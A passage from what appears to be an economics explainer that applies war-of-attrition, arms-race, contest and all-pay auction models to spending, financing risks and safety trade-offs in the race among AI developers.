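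The assumption matters because a weak firm that plans to stay for ever now risks losing money indefinitely, as its opponent might never leave. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that private information alone does not rule out lopsided equilibria, since a war of attrition with private information generally still has a continuum of them.

Levin's lecture notes contain a simpler version in which everyone knows both firms' costs, but each firm has a small chance of being a type that never quits. If that chance is 5% for both A and B, then at the quitting rates above, an ordinary A would certainly have left by year 18 and an ordinary B by year 36. Those dates can't differ in equilibrium, because a firm that is sure its rival will never quit should leave immediately. To make the dates match, B quits on the first day with probability 1 − √0.05, or 78%. A, the stronger firm, now wins about 85% of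 the time, up from a third. If the chance of a never-quitting type is only 1%, B quits on the first day 90% of the time.

So the less stubbornness there is, the faster the weaker side leaves. Myatt extends the result to firms that keep their valuations private. A firm that its rival has reason to think weaker leaves almost immediately, even when it values winning more than the rival does. This holds strictly only when the chance of endless resistance, or whatever else gives threats a consequence, is vanishingly small. In one of Myatt's examples, the weaker-looking player still wins 15% of the time, although it has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more.

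If firms that look weak quit quickly, something else must explain a long war. Myatt suggests that a firm may stay in because perceptions of relative strength can change. This fits AI fairly well, since the leading models are close in ability and a developer that looks weak this year may hope that its next model will reverse the ranking.

Firms also pay some of the costs of a war of attrition in advance. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) shows that even a small cost of preparing to stay in the contest longer, such as the cost of a larger line of credit, leaves only one equilibrium. The AI companies' long supply contracts are one such cost.

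### A known limit on funds

In the model, a firm quits immediately if everyone knows it will run out of money first, rather than fighting until the money is gone, as in the popular picture of attrition. Suppose again that both firms lose $100 billion a year, and that B can afford four years and A can afford more. A can be sure of winning the $600 billion prize by spending at most $400 billion, so it won't leave. B can't win, so it should quit on the first day.

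A longer limit only adds steps to the argument. If B can last ten years, then from the fourth year onwards A needs to spend at most another $600 billion to outlast it, so again A won't leave. B therefore can't expect to win by staying past year four. That year becomes the effective limit, and the first argument applies. Ødegaard and Zheng note that earlier writers gave all bidders in the dollar auction a common budget and used the same backward reasoning to rule out escalation.

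Exhaustion can explain a long war of attrition only if the firms are unsure how much money their rivals can raise. A developer that depends on investors may not know how much it can raise itself. If a developer published a reliable date for running out of cash, its competitors would have a reason to wait until then.

### Many firms and few places

The AI race has more than two contestants and may have room for more than one winner. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Bulow and Klemperer (1999) analyse N + K firms competing for N places. If a firm's costs end when it exits, the K − 1 firms with the least to gain drop out almost instantly, even though each firm's value is known only to that firm. The remaining N + 1 firms then compete until one of them quits.

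Suppose five developers compete in a market with room for two. While four or five remain, at least two more must leave before the others win. A firm that would quit during that period gains nothing by waiting, so it does better to leave immediately. Such firms all do so, and the field quickly shrinks to three. If those three are equal and face the costs and prize of the first example, each wins a place when either rival quits. Each rival therefore has to quit at only half the rate in that example, or 1/12 a year, to make staying worthwhile. On average, this last stage lasts four years and the firms spend $1,200 billion, the value of both places.

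The quick sorting depends on a firm's costs ending when it leaves. Bulow and Klemperer contrast this with a dispute over a technical standard, in which every company loses money until the industry settles on one, even companies that have given up on their own proposal. In that case, the time at which each firm leaves depends neither on the number of surplus firms nor on what the others do. Levin shows that when firms that quit keep paying part of their costs until the contest ends, surplus firms leave faster the smaller that part is. If it is a tenth, the stage with two surplus firms moves ten times as fast as it would if quitters kept paying all their costs.

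Myatt objects that Bulow and Klemperer select the symmetric equilibrium by assumption. If everyone can already see which firms look weakest, the K firms beyond what the market can support may all leave at once, without a final fight. Subtracting the number of firms the market can support from the number of big AI developers therefore does not necessarily show which firms will fight each other.

### Fit with the AI market

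A war of attrition requires a market that cannot support every firm that stays. American cinemas faced such a market after the Second World War, as television spread. Takahashi (2011), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, adapted Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two firms and fitted it to cinema closures between 1949 and 1955. In the estimated model, cinemas that are losing money stay open if they expect to outlast their competitors.

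Because demand for AI is growing, the case for a war of attrition has to rest on thin margins. In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that developers cannot lock in their customers, who can switch models by changing a setting. Cheap models with openly available weights also limit what the leaders can charge. One popular Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. The cost of training a leading model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. The labs "cannot stop and harvest", because a developer that does not put its profit into the next model will fall behind.

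Their precedent is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its revenue from the scanner to stay ahead, and by 1980 it needed rescuing.

This argument explains why *c* is high, but it also implies that *V* is low. If customers can leave at will and open models keep prices down, the last big developer left will not earn much either. With *V* at $200 billion and *c* still at $100 billion, the expected war lasts one year. A long and expensive contest makes sense only if the firms expect far more from victory than Garicano and Saa-Requejo do, perhaps because they believe the winner will build something no open model can match.

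The model also assumes that a firm that exits cannot return. In the dollar auction, though, a bidder can sit out several rounds and then bid again. Ødegaard and Zheng find equilibria with three bidders in which the lowest bidder keeps jumping into the lead until it trails the leader by a certain amount. A cloud company that shelved its own models but kept its data centres could also return, so a rival would be wrong to assume that it had won when the company left.

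A different war of attrition can arise over halting capability growth. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when firms are slow to learn that a rival has halted, each may wait for the other to halt first, even if both would prefer to halt together.

### Revenue, resale and the cost of leaving

In the basic model, a firm earns nothing while it stays in the race, owes nothing when it leaves, and gets nothing lasting for its money. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI. How relaxing one affects the length of the war depends on whether it changes *c* or *V*. In the table, each firm spends $100 billion a year in every case, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

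| Situation | *c* | *V* | Each firm's yearly hazard | Expected length | Joint outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comes back | 100 | 600 | 1/6 | 3 years | 600 |
| Each firm earns 40 a year while both compete | 60 | 600 | 1/10 | 5 years | 1,000 |
| Each firm earns 90 a year while both compete | 10 | 600 | 1/60 | 30 years | 6,000 |
| A firm that quits can still earn 200 in total from its assets | 100 | 400 | 1/4 | 2 years | 400 |

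Revenue prolongs the war because it makes staying in cheaper. The firms' joint losses still add up to $600 billion, but over a longer period. Bills that continue after a firm exits also prolong the war. If $40 billion of the annual $100 billion goes to suppliers under contracts the firm cannot escape, leaving saves only $60 billion a year, and the expected length is again five years. Long contracts for power and data centres therefore make the war last longer, even if no firm signed them to impress a rival.

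An asset that a firm can sell or let has the opposite effect, because the firm loses less if it quits. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices were rising even for older Nvidia chips. A developer that quit under those conditions could recover much of its investment, and a cloud company could rent its data centres to the rival that had beaten it. Prices might be much lower if the developer quit because demand had collapsed, since other firms would be selling too.

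The cost of staying in the race also depends on how well equipment holds its value. If new chips keep some of their value, another year costs less than the firm spends. Equipment the firm already owns adds to the cost because it loses value while the firm puts off selling it. A firm with $300 billion of equipment that loses a fifth of its value each year gives up $60 billion by waiting a year to sell, minus whatever the equipment earns in that year.

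Betto and Thomas model firms that build up capital in order to compete, which they call a war of investment. Each of two firms chooses how much to invest, and that determines how long it can stay in the contest. While both compete, they earn nothing and their capital wears out at a constant rate. When one firm's capital runs out, it recovers nothing, and the other collects monopoly profits and keeps its remaining capital. The more the winner invested beyond its rival, the more capital it has left.

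In the worked example, a firm's strength is the value of winning divided by a rate that sets how steeply the cost rises with the time it plans to stay. Strength is measured in years, and neither firm plans to stay longer than the weaker firm's strength, so the war has a maximum length. If both firms have a strength of six years, each is equally likely to plan any stay up to six years, and the war lasts two years on average. If one firm's strength is doubled to twelve years, the weaker firm stays out half the time, and the average length falls to one year.

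In this model the stronger firm has the advantage, whereas in the classic mixed equilibrium it quits sooner. The model produces this result without assuming a type of firm that never quits. It also suits AI better because firms have to order capacity before they know how long the contest will last. It is less realistic in treating the loser's capital as worthless, since an unsuccessful AI developer may own data centres that other firms want to rent. Adding that rental income would reduce the gap between winning and losing and weaken the incentive to invest.

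### When attrition becomes oligopoly

The third row of the table shows how a war of attrition gradually becomes ordinary competition. As the firms' revenue approaches their spending, *c* approaches zero and the expected length of the war grows without limit. Once each firm can cover its costs with the other still in the market, staying is better whatever the rival does, so every firm is the type that never quits in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The market is then an oligopoly, in which a few lasting sellers compete over prices and capacity and none has to leave.

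Several developers could survive side by side if each had its own captive customers. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) predicts little lasting profit from selling access to models. It expects developers to make their money by building AI into customers' operations and deliberately making it costly to switch. Garicano and Saa-Requejo mention learning from use as another possible source of lasting profit, with coding as a likely case. But strong learning could also favour the developer with the most users, as it did in internet search, and so make driving rivals out more valuable.

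Slower growth in training costs would also help, because a firm could then keep some of what it earned. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic told investors to expect its first quarterly operating profit, followed by a return to losses later in the year. On the attrition view, a firm accepts such losses to outlast a competitor, while on the oligopoly view they are an investment that each firm expects to recover with its competitors still in the market.

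The two views differ most clearly on what happens after a firm exits. In a war of attrition, the survivor stops spending as soon as its last rival leaves, because it was spending only to outlast that rival. In an oligopoly where demand exceeds capacity, the remaining firms take over the departed firm's customers and may well have to build more data centres to serve them.

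## Arms races and contests: the claim that everyone overspends

Models of arms races and contests predict how much rivals spend, whereas a war of attrition predicts how long they keep competing. Each firm in an arms race or contest chooses how much to spend, and the total can be far higher than the firms would have chosen together. Stopping in these models means cutting investment, and they predict little about who would leave the market.

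### Spending that answers spending

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, developed the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the yearly spending of two sides. Richardson assumed that they change over time as follows:

d*x*₁/d*t* = κ₁*x*₂ − β₁*x*₁ + γ₁

d*x*₂/d*t* = κ₂*x*₁ − β₂*x*₂ + γ₂

Here κ is how strongly a side reacts to its rival's spending, and β is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The last term, γ, covers every reason to spend that is unrelated to the rival's budget. For Richardson these were mostly old grievances between states, but for a cloud company they would include customer orders.

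Suppose side 2 permanently raises its spending by a dollar a year. Side 1 adjusts until its reaction and its burden balance again, by which time it has added κ₁/β₁ dollars. Side 2 then answers that increase with κ₂/β₂ dollars for each of side 1's. One round trip therefore turns a dollar into κ₁κ₂/(β₁β₂) dollars. Spending settles at a stable level if this echo is smaller than the original dollar, which requires

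β₁β₂ > κ₁κ₂.

Otherwise it grows without limit. Take two identical firms with β = 0.5 and γ = $10 billion, so that each would add $10 billion to its annual budget every year if nothing held it back:

| Reaction to the rival (κ) | Each firm's yearly spending |
|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at $20 billion |
| 0.4 | Settles at $100 billion |
| 0.45 | Settles at $200 billion |
| 0.5 | Rises by $10 billion a year without limit |
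| 0.6 | Eventually grows about 10% a year without limit |

Near the threshold, a slightly stronger reaction doubles the final level of spending. But rapid growth doesn't prove that a race has crossed the threshold. With κ at 0.4, the gap between current and final spending closes by only about a tenth each year, so two firms could escalate for a decade before their spending levels off.

Because the condition depends on the product of the two firms' burdens, greater resistance to spending at one firm can be enough to stabilize spending at both. If κ is 0.6 and investors in one firm become twice as resistant to spending, raising that firm's β to 1, the race stops escalating. Spending settles at about $79 billion a year for that firm and $114 billion for its rival.

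Richardson fitted the model to the arms budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913 and found a close match with the runaway case. But five years of budgets give only four yearly increases, which many models of accelerating spending would fit. The sides in the model also do not weigh costs against benefits. Richardson regarded the equations as describing how people would behave if they did not stop to think.

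*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives a similar account of AI. It describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in a cycle in which each escalation by one firm motivates another to keep up. The three had a $250 billion cloud market to defend. They could justify each round by saying they had plenty of money, which in Richardson's terms means a low β, and the essay adds that "with more commitment comes more confidence". Shortages of land, power and labour strengthened the reaction, since a rival would take whatever a firm did not buy.

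Sequoia Capital's essay supports this with a thought experiment about a company that knows AI will be as transformative as the internet and has no competitors. Sequoia argues that this company would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performed, build power plants in the right places and avoid committing itself to several years of construction at once. Building quickly is expensive because designs keep changing. Some industry experts told Sequoia that nobody would ever train a frontier model in the same data centre twice, because the chips would be out of date by the time the first training run ended.

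In the table above, removing the rival cuts spending from $100 billion a year to $20 billion. But Sequoia's claim is about speed, and the lone company might eventually build just as much. The comparison is also an imperfect test of waste, because a company without competitors has another reason to build slowly. Scarce capacity keeps its prices high, so its customers might well prefer the race.

Sequoia also suggests that overbuilding may be a rational defence, because only companies that can survive large write-offs can afford to compete. This mechanism is different because it works only if a rival responds to higher spending by giving up, which would make κ negative. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) examines which response to expect. In a contest for investors' money, such as the one between the rocket companies SpaceX and Blue Origin, extra investment by the leader makes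 the trailing firm's fundraising less effective. Open standards have the opposite effect, because the trailing firm can build on the leader's tools. Both effects occur in the AI race, where a cloud company that buys up the available electricity holds its rivals back and a developer that publishes its methods helps them catch up.

### A prize divided by spending

Firms that do stop to think can still overspend. The economist Gordon Tullock showed how in 1980, in a model of people competing for political favours. In a Tullock contest, a prize worth *V* goes to the contestants in proportion to their spending, or each has a chance of winning it in that proportion. If a firm spends *xᵢ* and all firms together spend *X*, its expected profit is

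*V* *xᵢ*/*X* − *xᵢ*.

An extra dollar enlarges the firm's share, but by less and less as its own spending grows. The firm does best to continue until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

*V*(*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*² = 1.

With *n* equal firms, *X* is *n* times *xᵢ*, and the condition becomes

*xᵢ* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

For a prize of $1 trillion, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Firms | Each spends | Total | Each firm's profit |
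|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 750 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 10 |

The example is illustrative, and its total for four firms resembles the 2026 capex of the four largest cloud companies only by a coincidence of round numbers. The $1 trillion prize is an assumption, and the contest happens once, whereas capex recurs every year.

In this model, spending only determines how the prize is divided. If all four firms cut their budgets in half, each would still get a quarter of the trillion, and its profit would rise from $62.5 billion to about $156 billion. But a firm that expected the other three to keep to the lower budget could raise its own to about $249 billion and make a profit of $221 billion. Without a way to enforce the cut, all four go back to spending $187.5 billion each.

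The contest differs from Richardson's arms race in how firms react to each other. With two equal firms, neither has a reason to respond to a small change in the other's budget. With four equal firms, a firm whose rival spent an extra $10 billion should cut its own spending by about $3.3 billion, because a dollar now buys a smaller share. In Sequoia's account, Amazon raises its spending when Microsoft does. Simultaneous increases by all the cloud companies can't show which model is right, because news that the prize is larger would raise everyone's spending in the contest too. Rivals' responses to an increase that one company made for its own reasons would be more informative.

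The model also predicts, to a limited extent, which firms take part. When four firms spend $750 billion in total, an outsider's first dollar would earn it about $1.33. A fifth firm would therefore join unless it had to pay at least a third more than the others for the same computing power. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a related model in which every team pays and one wins. Only the most competitive teams enter, so the number of contestants is unlikely to be large. A firm that stays out for this reason never joins the race, whereas in a war of attrition it would fight before quitting.

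Fudenberg and Koh use Tullock's rule to divide profits in the leading example of *Racing to Ruin*. A common extension raises each firm's spending to a power *d* before calculating the shares, so *d* determines how much a small lead in spending increases a firm's share. Equal firms then each spend *d* times as much as under the original rule. For four firms, the total is $375 billion when *d* is one half and the full $1 trillion when *d* is 4/3. If *d* is any higher, the four can't all compete with equal, definite budgets. At 1.4, for example, there is an equilibrium in which three firms each spend about $311 billion and the fourth stays out. Some set of definite budgets is still an equilibrium until *d* exceeds 2, after which firms have to make their budgets unpredictable.

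### When the highest bid takes everything

The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize and everyone pays their own bid. It might describe a race in which the company with the largest training run gets all the customers.

With two bidders who both value the prize at *V*, no definite bid can last. A rival would top any bid below *V* by a dollar. Against a bid of *V* it would bid nothing, and then bidding *V* would make no sense. So each bidder has to be unpredictable. Let *F*(*b*) be the probability that the rival bids less than *b*. A bid of *b* earns

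*V* *F*(*b*) − *b*

on average. All the bids a player is willing to make must earn the same amount, and a bid of zero earns nothing, so

*F*(*b*) = *b*/*V*.

Every bid between zero and *V* is therefore equally likely. The average bid is half the prize, so the two bids add up to *V* on average and neither bidder expects a profit.

For the $1 trillion prize, the winner pays $667 billion on average and the loser $333 billion. In half of all cases the two together spend more than the prize is worth, and in one case in eight they spend over $1.5 trillion. Neither company has made a mistake when this happens, so an observer who sees spending exceed any plausible return can't conclude from the total alone that the companies have miscalculated.

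Two firms in the classic war of attrition also spend a combined *V* on average, but the winner stops paying when the loser quits. In the all-pay auction, the winner has already committed its full bid, as a cloud company does when it orders data centres years ahead.

Spending falls when the bidders are unequal. If the prize is worth $1 trillion to one firm and $500 billion to the other, the second stays out half the time. Their combined spending averages $375 billion, compared with $500 billion if both valued the prize at $500 billion. Firms spend the most when they are closely matched, as the leading AI developers are, so rising budgets may partly reflect firms catching up with one another.

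### A contest with a boom and a bust

*V* is fixed in both models, so extra spending is pure waste from the firms' point of view. But data centres produce something people want. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, accounts for this. In its model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. The paper compares the capital they commit with the socially efficient amount, at which another dollar of investment would return one dollar to society.

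When calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, the model gives investment of about 1.5 times the efficient level, so about one dollar in three would be excessive. The paper calls this baseline conservative. If demand is less elastic, meaning that customers respond less to price cuts, the ratio rises to about three, and about two dollars in three would be excessive.

An example much simpler than the BIS model shows why firms overspend. Suppose the industry's revenue is 40√*X*, where *X* is total investment and both are in billions of dollars, so quadrupling investment only doubles revenue. If the four firms acted as one, they would invest $400 billion, collect $800 billion and keep $400 billion. At that level, another dollar of investment would add a dollar to the industry's revenue. But if revenue is shared in proportion to investment, as in the Tullock contest, the firm that spends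 the extra dollar gains $1.75 in revenue, of which 75 cents comes from its rivals. Economists call this business stealing. Because of it, the four firms keep investing until their total reaches $1,225 billion, about three times what they would invest if they acted as one. Revenue is then $1,400 billion, and joint profit has fallen to $175 billion.

The excess grows when revenue responds less to investment. If quadrupling investment raises revenue by only about 41%, four firms invest nearly five times as much as they would if they decided jointly. This happens because extra capacity does little to enlarge the market, but a firm can still gain by taking a larger share of it.

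Firms would overspend less if the contest had more winners. *The AI investment race* cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis of contests with several winners. If the $1 trillion prize is split equally between two winners, and the four firms compete under Tullock's rule, total spending falls from $750 billion to about $583 billion. With three winners it falls to about $361 billion, because only one firm misses out.

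Overinvestment becomes a financial risk when firms commit early. In the BIS model, firms rush to invest to get a head start, which makes a bust more likely. To see why in the simple example, suppose the technology is equally likely to be very productive, with revenue of 60√*X*, or disappointing, with revenue of 20√*X*. Firms that commit before they know which will base their investment on the average of the two and invest the same $1,225 billion. If the technology disappoints, they take in only $700 billion and lose $525 billion. If they had invested the $400 billion that was best for them jointly, they would have broken even. If all the firms had waited to find out, they would have invested about $306 billion in the bad case and made a small profit.

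No firm can safely wait alone if early builders get the best sites and the first customers. The loss in the bad case also grows with the size of the boom, which matches the paper's finding that larger booms end in deeper busts.

### Debt, circular financing and contagion

Debt determines who bears that loss. The large cloud companies once paid for most of their building out of profits, but *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) describes a rising share financed by long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep borrowing off their balance sheets. Suppose the firms in the example borrowed $800 billion of their $1,225 billion. If revenue came to $700 billion, shareholders would lose their entire $425 billion and lenders would lose $100 billion, before interest. Because lenders bear part of the loss, shareholders may favour a riskier investment than they would have made with only their own money.

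Indebted firms may then have to sell assets quickly, and the BIS paper stresses that AI hardware is specialised. The natural buyers of a failed company's chips are other AI companies, which have just suffered the same disappointment. To raise the missing $100 billion, firms would have to sell equipment that cost $200 billion if it fetched half its original price, or $500 billion if it fetched a fifth. Each of these forced sales, which economists call fire sales, also lowers the price for the next seller. In the BIS model, fire-sale losses increase with debt.

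The third source of fragility is circular financing, in which companies that trade with each other also finance each other. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) defines an investment by one AI firm in another as circular if the two also had a supplier–customer relationship at any time between 2021 and 2025. The investor may be the other firm's supplier, its customer, or both. In 64% of the cases found, the investor was the supplier.

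Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, and the developer gets computing power it could not otherwise afford. Both may have sound reasons for the deal. Frost and colleagues note that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the business is growing, which outside lenders often cannot. The customer secures a scarce input. Yet the chipmaker's own money funded some of the demand that seems to justify building more chips. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, describes the same money moving between a few firms and reappearing as demand.

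The definition covers relationships over five years and does not require the investment to have paid for the purchases, so a developer that bought ordinary cloud services from one of its investors would count. Frost and colleagues classify 46.4% of the value of deals between AI firms as circular, but they include the full value of a deal even if only one of several investors also trades with the target. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly half the money went straight back to the investor.

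In a contest, circular financing lets a developer with little cash bid as if it had a large company's balance sheet. That makes the contestants more equal, which raises spending. It also makes them more exposed to each other's failures. If the developer fails, the chipmaker that invested in it loses both its investment and a customer. The chipmaker may then have to cut its support for another developer that was otherwise sound. *The AI investment race* finds in its network analysis that one firm's failure can spread through such chains, especially when the network is concentrated. Poor disclosure makes this risk hard for lenders to detect. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that companies may have pledged the same asset more than once.

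### How the spending stops

According to *The AI investment race*, the boom can last only if AI proves highly productive. If revenue disappoints, lenders and investors withdraw and firms have to cut back. These outside funders therefore largely decide when firms stop, whereas in chicken a firm gives way to a rival, and in a war of attrition it quits when it decides that a rival will outlast it.

Chia Der Jiun, head of Singapore's central bank, thinks the race may slow or wind down if somebody wins it, or if markets lose faith in it and make financing more expensive, TechNode Global reports. In the Tullock contest, if higher financing costs made every dollar of investment cost the four firms $1.25, total investment would fall from $750 billion to $600 billion, with all four still competing. Debt can make the adjustment much more abrupt, because a company that can't refinance its loans can't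 choose how gradually it cuts.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that studies of individual tasks often find time savings of 20–50%, while estimates of AI's long-term effect on productivity growth across the economy tend to be below 1%. AI can work and still disappoint by earning too little to repay what firms spent on it, particularly if they compete away the profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, reports that the same document makes this point using contest modelling, in which the surplus left for the sector shrinks and may become negative as firms commit more capital.

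Such a bust would cut investment without necessarily halting capability growth. The data centres would still exist, and a fire sale would make computing power cheap for any developer that still had money. A bust might also concentrate the industry. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns of a collapse like those of the railways, in which dominant firms absorb their rivals. In the Tullock contest, a merger of four equal firms into two would reduce total spending from $750 billion to $500 billion and raise each survivor's profit from $62.5 billion to $250 billion, so the survivors could better afford another round.

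### Whether the extra spending is wasted

Part of what the firms lose by overspending may be someone else's gain. Sequoia Capital calls the building boom "effectively a subsidy" for startups, because the cloud companies bear much of the risk and their rivalry should keep prices down. Sequoia invests in startups and so has an interest in this view, but the economics is sound, because a benefit that users receive without paying for it is part of the social return on investment.

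The example with revenue of 40√*X* shows how large such benefits would have to be. Suppose every extra dollar of revenue comes with some additional benefit, or harm, to people outside the industry. The four firms ignore it and invest $1,225 billion in every case:

| Effect on others per dollar of revenue | Efficient investment ($ billion) | Actual investment relative to efficient |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.25 | 225 | 5.4 times |
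| None | 400 | 3.1 times |
| +$0.25 | 625 | 2.0 times |
| +$0.40 | 784 | 1.6 times |
| +$0.75 | 1,225 | Equal |
| +$1 | 1,600 | 0.8 times |

Whether these firms overspend depends on why their revenue grows so slowly. If extra capacity drives down prices, customers gain what the companies lose. With the demand curve that would produce this revenue, customers get exactly a dollar of benefit for every dollar of revenue, and the firms build too little. If revenue instead flattens because firms duplicate each other's work or install chips that are obsolete before anyone needs them, nobody gains, and the firms build three times too much. The first row might apply if faster progress made a disaster more likely, a cost that the BIS paper's financial accounting leaves out.

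The best evidence that the benefits are large comes from the market for access to models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models sold on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for software developers. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and newer models from rival firms took about four fifths of the lost share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such business stealing amounts to only three quarters of the benefit that buyers receive and do not pay for, so on that measure the race produces too little investment.

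The estimate holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the extra spending by rivals when one firm improves its model. It also relies on a particular model of demand and on the assumption that prices don't respond to competition. The buyers on OpenRouter switch more readily than most. The study estimates the value of models, whereas most of the investment is in hardware. The result therefore doesn't refute the BIS paper, because firms could be doing too little to improve their models and still be building too many data centres.

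Low current returns don't prove waste either. Mete Kılıç and Şelale Tüzel studied almost fifty years of records from listed American companies and found that about one in five invested heavily despite below-average productivity, according to a summary in USC Marshall's *Quoted*. These companies were roughly four times as likely as others to make a major leap in performance within a few years. This is a reason not to judge an investment by its early revenue, but it doesn't show whether rivals chasing the same leap are together spending too much.

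The dotcom boom of the 1990s provides some support for the optimists. It left behind fibre-optic cables that later carried broadband, and server capacity that looked excessive in 2001 had become essential by 2005 (Taipei Times, 2026). The buildings and power connections of AI data centres may last as long as those cables, but the chips age much faster. According to an essay in The Asset, some of the equipment securing AI loans may be obsolete before borrowers have repaid them.

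The dotcom boom relied mainly on shares, not debt, so its collapse hurt shareholders without threatening the banking system. A boom financed by borrowing could leave users with equally useful infrastructure and cheap computing, but do more damage when it ended, because the losses could spread to lenders and to companies that had never entered the race.

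## The claim that racing pays whatever rivals do

A race to build AGI could lead firms to overspend, but it could also end in a disaster that harms everyone. In a family of models by economists and AI researchers, even the prospect of a very large disaster doesn't make any player stop. Stopping here means halting capability growth, or at least slowing it enough to make the system safe. Every player would prefer that nobody raced, but each races anyway because its rivals will race whether or not it does.

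### Trading safety for speed

The oldest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team draws a random skill level, then chooses its level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions equals the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

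Skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ. If μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its level of precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *e* times the level of precautions. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The two effects balance when the level of precautions is μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Teams with more rivals take fewer precautions because each is less likely to win, which makes the added danger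 from its own AI less likely to matter.

If the teams know all the skill levels, the most skilled team wins, and its safety depends on its lead. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.3 allows precautions of 0.3 and leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If the leader took any more care, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own precautions. The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
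|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team has a reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when teams know only their own skill, μ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

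No team in this model can withdraw, so the model explains why racers are careless but not why they keep racing. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) comes closer to explaining that. Each player chooses how much to restrain its technology. Less restraint improves its odds in a Tullock contest, but beyond some unknown limit the technology destroys everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the least restrained player, so a player more careful than its rivals lowers its own odds without making anyone safer. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the one that values winning most.

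Competing players may accept some risk of disaster even when the prize is small. Suppose that winning is a tenth as good as disaster is bad, that the risk grows in proportion to the lack of restraint, and that a player with half the restraint of its only rival is eight times as likely to win. The safest equilibrium then carries a 6.7% risk of disaster with two players, 6.1% with three and about 4.5% with five. A lone developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway. If a 10% difference in restraint makes the less restrained player 17 times as likely to win, the risk with two players is 42%. In these examples, risk is highest with two players because a small cut in restraint is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players.

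### Baseline and accelerated development

In the RAND study by Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to get there first. If only one accelerates, the slower country gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

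Let M be the average of A and B. Let G be the expected gain from being the only one to accelerate, before counting the cost:

G = (½ − *x*)(A − B).

With A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, M is 60 and G is 16. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome for the country | Formula | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | M + G − *c* | 66 | 46 |
| Both keep to baseline (R) | M | 60 | 60 |
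| Both accelerate (P) | M − *c* | 50 | 30 |
| Keeps to baseline alone (S) | M − G − *c* | 34 | 14 |

When G exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* exceeds G, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Restraint then makes sense for a country that thinks the chance of its rival also showing restraint is above G/*c*. This threshold is 53% when *c* is 30 and would be only 10% if *c* were 160, so in this model fear of disaster does make cooperation easier.

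But it does so only for a country that has some hope that its rival will show restraint. Against a rival that accelerates, a country gets M − *c* if it accelerates too and M − G − *c* if it doesn't. Because *c* is subtracted from both, accelerating is better by G, which is 16, however large *c* becomes.

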